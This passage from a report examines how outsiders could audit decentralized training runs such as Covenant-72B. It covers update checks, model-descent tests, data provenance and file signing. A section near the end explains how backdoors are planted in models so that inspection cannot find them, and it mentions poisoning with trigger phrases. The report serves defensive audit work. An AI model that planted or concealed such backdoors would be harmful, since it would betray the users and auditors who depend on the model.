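| Intermediate checkpoints | – | Hosts upload weights after each epoch; how many remain public is not established | Several are public | Pluralis saved them; release not established | – |
| Code | – | Client is public | Public; the version in use at each point is not established | Public | Model code is public; competitors chose their own training methods |
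| Training text | – | Three named collections | One named collection, then a mixture described by type | One named collection | 12 unnamed datasets |
| Order of the text | – | Depends on a seed from the contract | Participants had assigned portions; a full record is not established | – | Each competitor chose |
| Accepted updates | – | – | In participants' own storage; survival not established | – | None, since competitors submitted whole models |
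| On-chain records | – | Participants, phases and witness reports | Registrations, scores and storage locations | None known | Block hashes that helped select the test text |
| Organizer's signature | – | – | None known beyond Hugging Face's "verified" mark | – | – |
| Sources | Lidin and colleagues | Lidin and colleagues; Nous Research | Lidin and colleagues; Covenant AI | Avraham and colleagues | dendriteholdings |

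### Repeated tests and unrepeated runs

Nobody is known to have independently repeated any of these five runs. Repeating a benchmark test is much cheaper. Lidin and colleagues did this for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, with the same testing software they used for their own model.

The results table that dendriteholdings published for Teutonic-I includes seven scores for Covenant-72B that match Lidin and colleagues' figures after rounding. The table's scores have an extra decimal place, so someone either reran the tests or had the unrounded results. Small changes in the setup can affect such scores. For INTELLECT-1 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Lidin and colleagues report 77.4%, while an earlier page from the same project, Templar Research's *Covenant72B*, gives 77.7%.

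Teutonic-I's own scores are harder to check because its description leaves out the test settings, and nobody has independently reproduced them. The repository also lacks the tokenizer files, which turn text into the numbers the model reads, so a user would first have to find the matching tokenizer.

In the Teutonic competition, a challenger had to beat the current best model by a set margin, at a significance level of 0.001. If every challenger had been better by exactly that margin, luck would have produced about two wins in 2,163 contests, compared with the 203 that occurred. An outsider could in principle repeat the contests, because the hash of a blockchain block helped determine the test text, but would also need the 12 unnamed datasets.

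Pluralis compared its run with a conventional one, and Avraham and colleagues report that the losses stayed close together. This is good evidence that the method works, but Pluralis made the comparison itself. Even an independent benchmark result would show only how capable a model is, not which text or updates produced it.

### An audit of Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is probably the best candidate for an audit, because its participants' updates passed through storage that other people could read. One update was about 2 gigabytes and covered about 11.8 million tokens, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens would produce about 93,000 updates, totaling roughly 186 terabytes. Downloading them at 500 megabits per second would take about five weeks.

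Lidin and colleagues' final shared checkpoint came after 6,190 rounds, with an average of 16.9 contributors per round. At 11.8 million tokens per update, that is 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than they report. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report from early in the run, says the company could only estimate the number of tokens, because participants sent back only their updates and could speed up their own software. The company also adjusted its estimate for failed uploads. This probably explains the gap, which is therefore not a sign of dishonesty, but an auditor couldn't confirm either total from the updates alone.

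It is not known whether anyone kept the updates. Each participant stored their own in a private Cloudflare account and posted the location and a read key on the blockchain. Covenant AI describes the result as "transparent, time-stamped records of contributions". The blockchain records where an update was stored, but the participant could delete the file. A participant who contributed to every round would have had to pay to store about 12 terabytes, with no obvious reason to continue after the run. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor probably made participants even less likely to keep the files.

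#### Adding up the updates

If the updates survive, an auditor could start with a short stretch near the end. Lidin and colleagues tested the model after round 6,100 and again after round 6,190. They released intermediate checkpoints, and if the one from round 6,100 is among them, the auditor needs only about 1,500 updates. These would take up 3 terabytes and about 13 hours to download at 500 megabits per second. The calculation is

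θ(6,190) = θ(6,100) − (α × average update, added up over the 90 rounds)

Suppose one weight is 0.5000 in the earlier checkpoint, α is 0.65, and the average updates for that weight add up to 0.0120. The later checkpoint should then contain 0.5000 − 0.65 × 0.0120 = 0.4922. If it contains 0.4950 instead, the difference is too large to be rounding, and either the published weights or the list of updates is wrong.

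The auditor would repeat this for every weight, scaling the updates as the hosts did. A match would show that nobody had changed the model between the two checkpoints except through the listed updates. The check requires no training, so a university could easily afford it. The auditor would also need a record of every change to the settings, because Covenant AI revised the reward rules during the run and shortened the time allowed for training when participants became faster.

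#### Selection and local training

To check whether the validator chose fairly, an auditor would also need the rejected updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, so the validator left out about 46,000 over the whole run. With those included, the archive would be about 300 terabytes. The auditor would also need the text the validator used for its tests, and it is unclear whether anyone saved a record of that.

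Outsiders would find it even harder to establish what each participant did between rounds. Lidin and colleagues report that participants in Templar-1B received a basic training program they could adapt to their own machines, and Covenant AI's remarks about faster software suggest similar freedom in the larger run. An auditor who reran the official program might therefore get a different update from the one an honest participant submitted. The auditor could still test whether an update improved the model on its assigned text, but would have to rely on the participant's word about the rest of their work.

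The number of participants is much easier to check. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 on the blockchain. The other figure in circulation, 20, is the most that could contribute to any one round. Anyone can repeat the count, which is a minimum because a registration can change owners, though one person could also have held several registrations.

#### The text

For the main phase, the auditor could download the public text collection DCLM, convert it with the same tokenizer, and compare the result with the files Covenant AI gave participants, if those files are still available. This would reveal added documents.

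The last 90 rounds used a different mixture of about 14.2 billion tokens. Lidin and colleagues break it down by type: 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text. They cite work the mixture draws on, but the percentages don't identify individual documents. This phase used only 1.3% of the tokens but raised the MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below LLaMA-2-70B. An auditor with little money should probably examine this text first, looking for poisoned documents and test questions.

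#### The chat version

Outsiders must rely on the organizer's word most for the chat model. It was tuned offline for 36,500 steps on shorter conversations and 20,500 on longer ones. Lidin and colleagues describe the general types of data but give no record that would let someone else reproduce every step. A backdoor added during this tuning would not change the shared run's checkpoints or updates.

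Accounts differ on who did the tuning. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* credits Gradients, a different Bittensor subnet. TAO Daily may be describing another version, but a user would need to resolve this discrepancy to know who last changed the weights.

Repeating the tuning would be affordable. During the shared run, one machine with eight B200s processed 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes. At that speed, 14.8 billion tokens would take about 17 days and cost around $21,000 at Cruz's price of $50 an hour. The auditor would need Covenant AI to provide the exact data and the order in which it was used, and rounding would probably still keep the auditor's model from matching the released one exactly.

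### Testing whether one model descends from another

Outsiders can test some claims about a model's origin without records from the training run. For example, *Covenant-72B* states that participants trained the model from scratch. If someone had secretly started from a Meta model, traces of Meta's weights would probably remain in the released model.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) look for these traces in the order of a model's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary because training starts from random weights, and shuffling the units together with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Further training usually leaves each unit in its place, so unit 7 of a descendant should still resemble unit 7 of its ancestor, while unit 7 of an unrelated model could resemble any of that ancestor's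 units.

The test compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other and finds the best one-to-one matching. It then measures how well the matching preserves the order:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its match's position. Suppose units 1 to 5 in a five-unit layer match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 respectively. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9, which suggests a common origin. If they match units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 instead, Σd² is 22 and r is −0.1, about what chance would give. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

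#### How often the tests are wrong

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent. The test even worked on a model that had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor. Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. One descendant of Llama 2 gave answers that differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

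A threshold of 1% wrongly flags about 1% of unrelated pairs. Related pairs score far below 1%, so a tester can use a much stricter threshold to make false alarms extremely rare.

This guarantee doesn't help if a developer hides a model's origin by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which matches units in two ways and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. The test also detected a related model after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main blocks of hidden units.

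The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different starting weights. One of four comparisons gave 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the common 5% threshold but was still far from the values for related models.

More recent methods are faster. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a method that perfectly separated related from unrelated models on its benchmarks, even after changes made to disguise a model's origin. On GPT-2, an old and small language model, it was 76 times faster than the nearest comparably robust method. It also correctly classified three related and seven unrelated public models. These samples are small, and a method that wrongly flagged 35% of unrelated models would still have about a 5%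 chance of classifying all seven correctly.

The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) lets a tester download 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the usual 15 gigabytes. It compares this sample with known models and can decline to give a verdict. It can also detect mixtures of models and estimate each parent's share from many weights at once. For example, if a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.6 in the other and 0.5 in the mixture, the second parent contributed 75%. Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent.

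Other methods don't need the weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the outputs of two models from 250 runs of each, and it can find similarities between models that share no weights, such as when one was trained on the other's answers. It is better for deciding which models to investigate than for proving that one was derived from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on a model's tendency to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. Developers make this kind of test possible by publishing the order of their training text.

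#### Using the tests on the released models

No published descent test for Covenant-72B is known. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models would be worth comparing with it, as they have the same number of layers and width. The second test can also compare models whose layers have different sizes. Comparing the base and chat versions would presumably confirm that one came from the other.

Teutonic-I's description doesn't identify the weights the first competitor started from. The table that reports its results also lists a model called Quasar 10B, whose name matches Teutonic-I's architecture. Quasar 10B scored 49.6% on MMLU, compared with Teutonic-I's 75.3%. A descent test could show whether the competition started from Quasar 10B, or whether a later competitor brought in layers from elsewhere. Neither would necessarily break the rules, since competitors could improve the model however they liked,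 but users would learn more about where the weights came from.

These tests can't rule out tampering by an organizer. If Covenant AI had planted a backdoor during the chat tuning, the chat model would still descend from the base model, so it would pass easily.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that auditors can't always find a backdoor by studying a model's weights, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

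The first method hides a digital signature check inside a model that sorts inputs into categories. An attacker with the secret key can change small details of any input so that they form a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose. Nobody without the key can produce such an input in a reasonable time, so testers would never see the backdoored model behave differently from the clean one. But someone who read the weights might notice the signature check.

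The second method hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks that contain random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a specially shaped distribution instead of the usual one, then trains the network normally. To tell the two distributions apart, an inspector would have to solve a hard mathematical problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues didn't demonstrate the second method on a large language model, and a real attacker might well use something cruder. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, for example, came from repeated trigger phrases and weren't designed to withstand inspection. Searching for backdoors is therefore still worthwhile, but an auditor who finds none has learned fairly little, because the most careful attacker would use one that the search can't detect.

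Recomputing the training would not catch the second method either if the auditor accepted the organizer's random starting weights. A published recipe with a fixed seed, like CrowdGPT's, would largely solve this. The organizer could still try many seeds and keep the most convenient one, unless it promised to take the seed from a future block on a public blockchain. It is not established how Covenant AI chose the starting weights for Covenant-72B.

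### Signatures on model files

Signing a model is much simpler than proving how someone trained it. Hugging Face displays a hash for large files in a repository. Like CrowdGPT's checksums, the hash helps users detect damaged files, but an attacker who replaced a file through the organizer's account would also change the hash on the page.

Hugging Face also marks uploads as "verified" when they have a signature it recognizes. The mark doesn't mean that anyone examined the weights for backdoors. It appears in the Covenant account's repository for the base model, beside a change that corrected two swapped settings for the start and end of a text. It also appears beside files for the chat version. The same user, joellidin, presumably the lead author Joel Lidin, made both uploads, so someone who took over that account might have been able to replace either model.

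The correction was harmless and useful, but it shows that a repository can change after people have started using a model. An auditor should therefore record the exact version and the hash of every file. Otherwise the audit might not apply to the files someone downloads a month later.

Developers can also sign all the files in a model together. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this that works with Sigstore's short-lived keys. A user who knows which account should have signed the model can check a copy downloaded from any website. None of the five organizers is known to use the tool.

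A decentralized run could do better by having its participants sign too. In Covenant-72B, every host was supposed to have the same weights at the end of a round. If 15 of 17 participants had signed the same hash of their weights after round 6,190, Covenant AI could not have published a different file as the result without their noticing. This would require their copies to match to the last bit. Signing would add almost nothing to the cost of the run. Participants couldn't sign for the chat tuning in the same way, because they had no part in it.

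### Who could pay for an audit

Repeating all of Covenant-72B's shared training would take about 31,000 hours on one machine with eight B200s and cost roughly $1.6 million at Cruz's price. Repeating 1% of the updates would cost about $16,000, but the results would only be approximate without the participants' leftover values and exact software. Adding up the updates and testing for descent would cost much less, because neither requires training.

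Organizers have a reason to pay for an audit, since a good result would make their models more attractive, but they could choose a friendly auditor or limit what the auditor saw. EleutherAI and its partners dealt with a similar problem by hiring outside consultants to examine safetensors and publishing the findings, including the unflattering ones. Bittensor could set aside part of a subnet's emissions for audits. Its token holders would benefit financially from a favourable result, so someone else would have to choose the auditor.

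Users may not be willing to pay much for an audit. Hugging Face counted only 181 downloads of Teutonic-I in a month. A company planning to build a product on one of these models would have a stronger reason to pay, but it could choose a better-documented model instead. Universities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the poisoning experiments, have relevant skills and a smaller financial stake.

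Former participants could easily compare any copy of Covenant-72B they kept with the published checkpoint from the same round. This check would be most convincing if several participants who didn't know each other got the same result.
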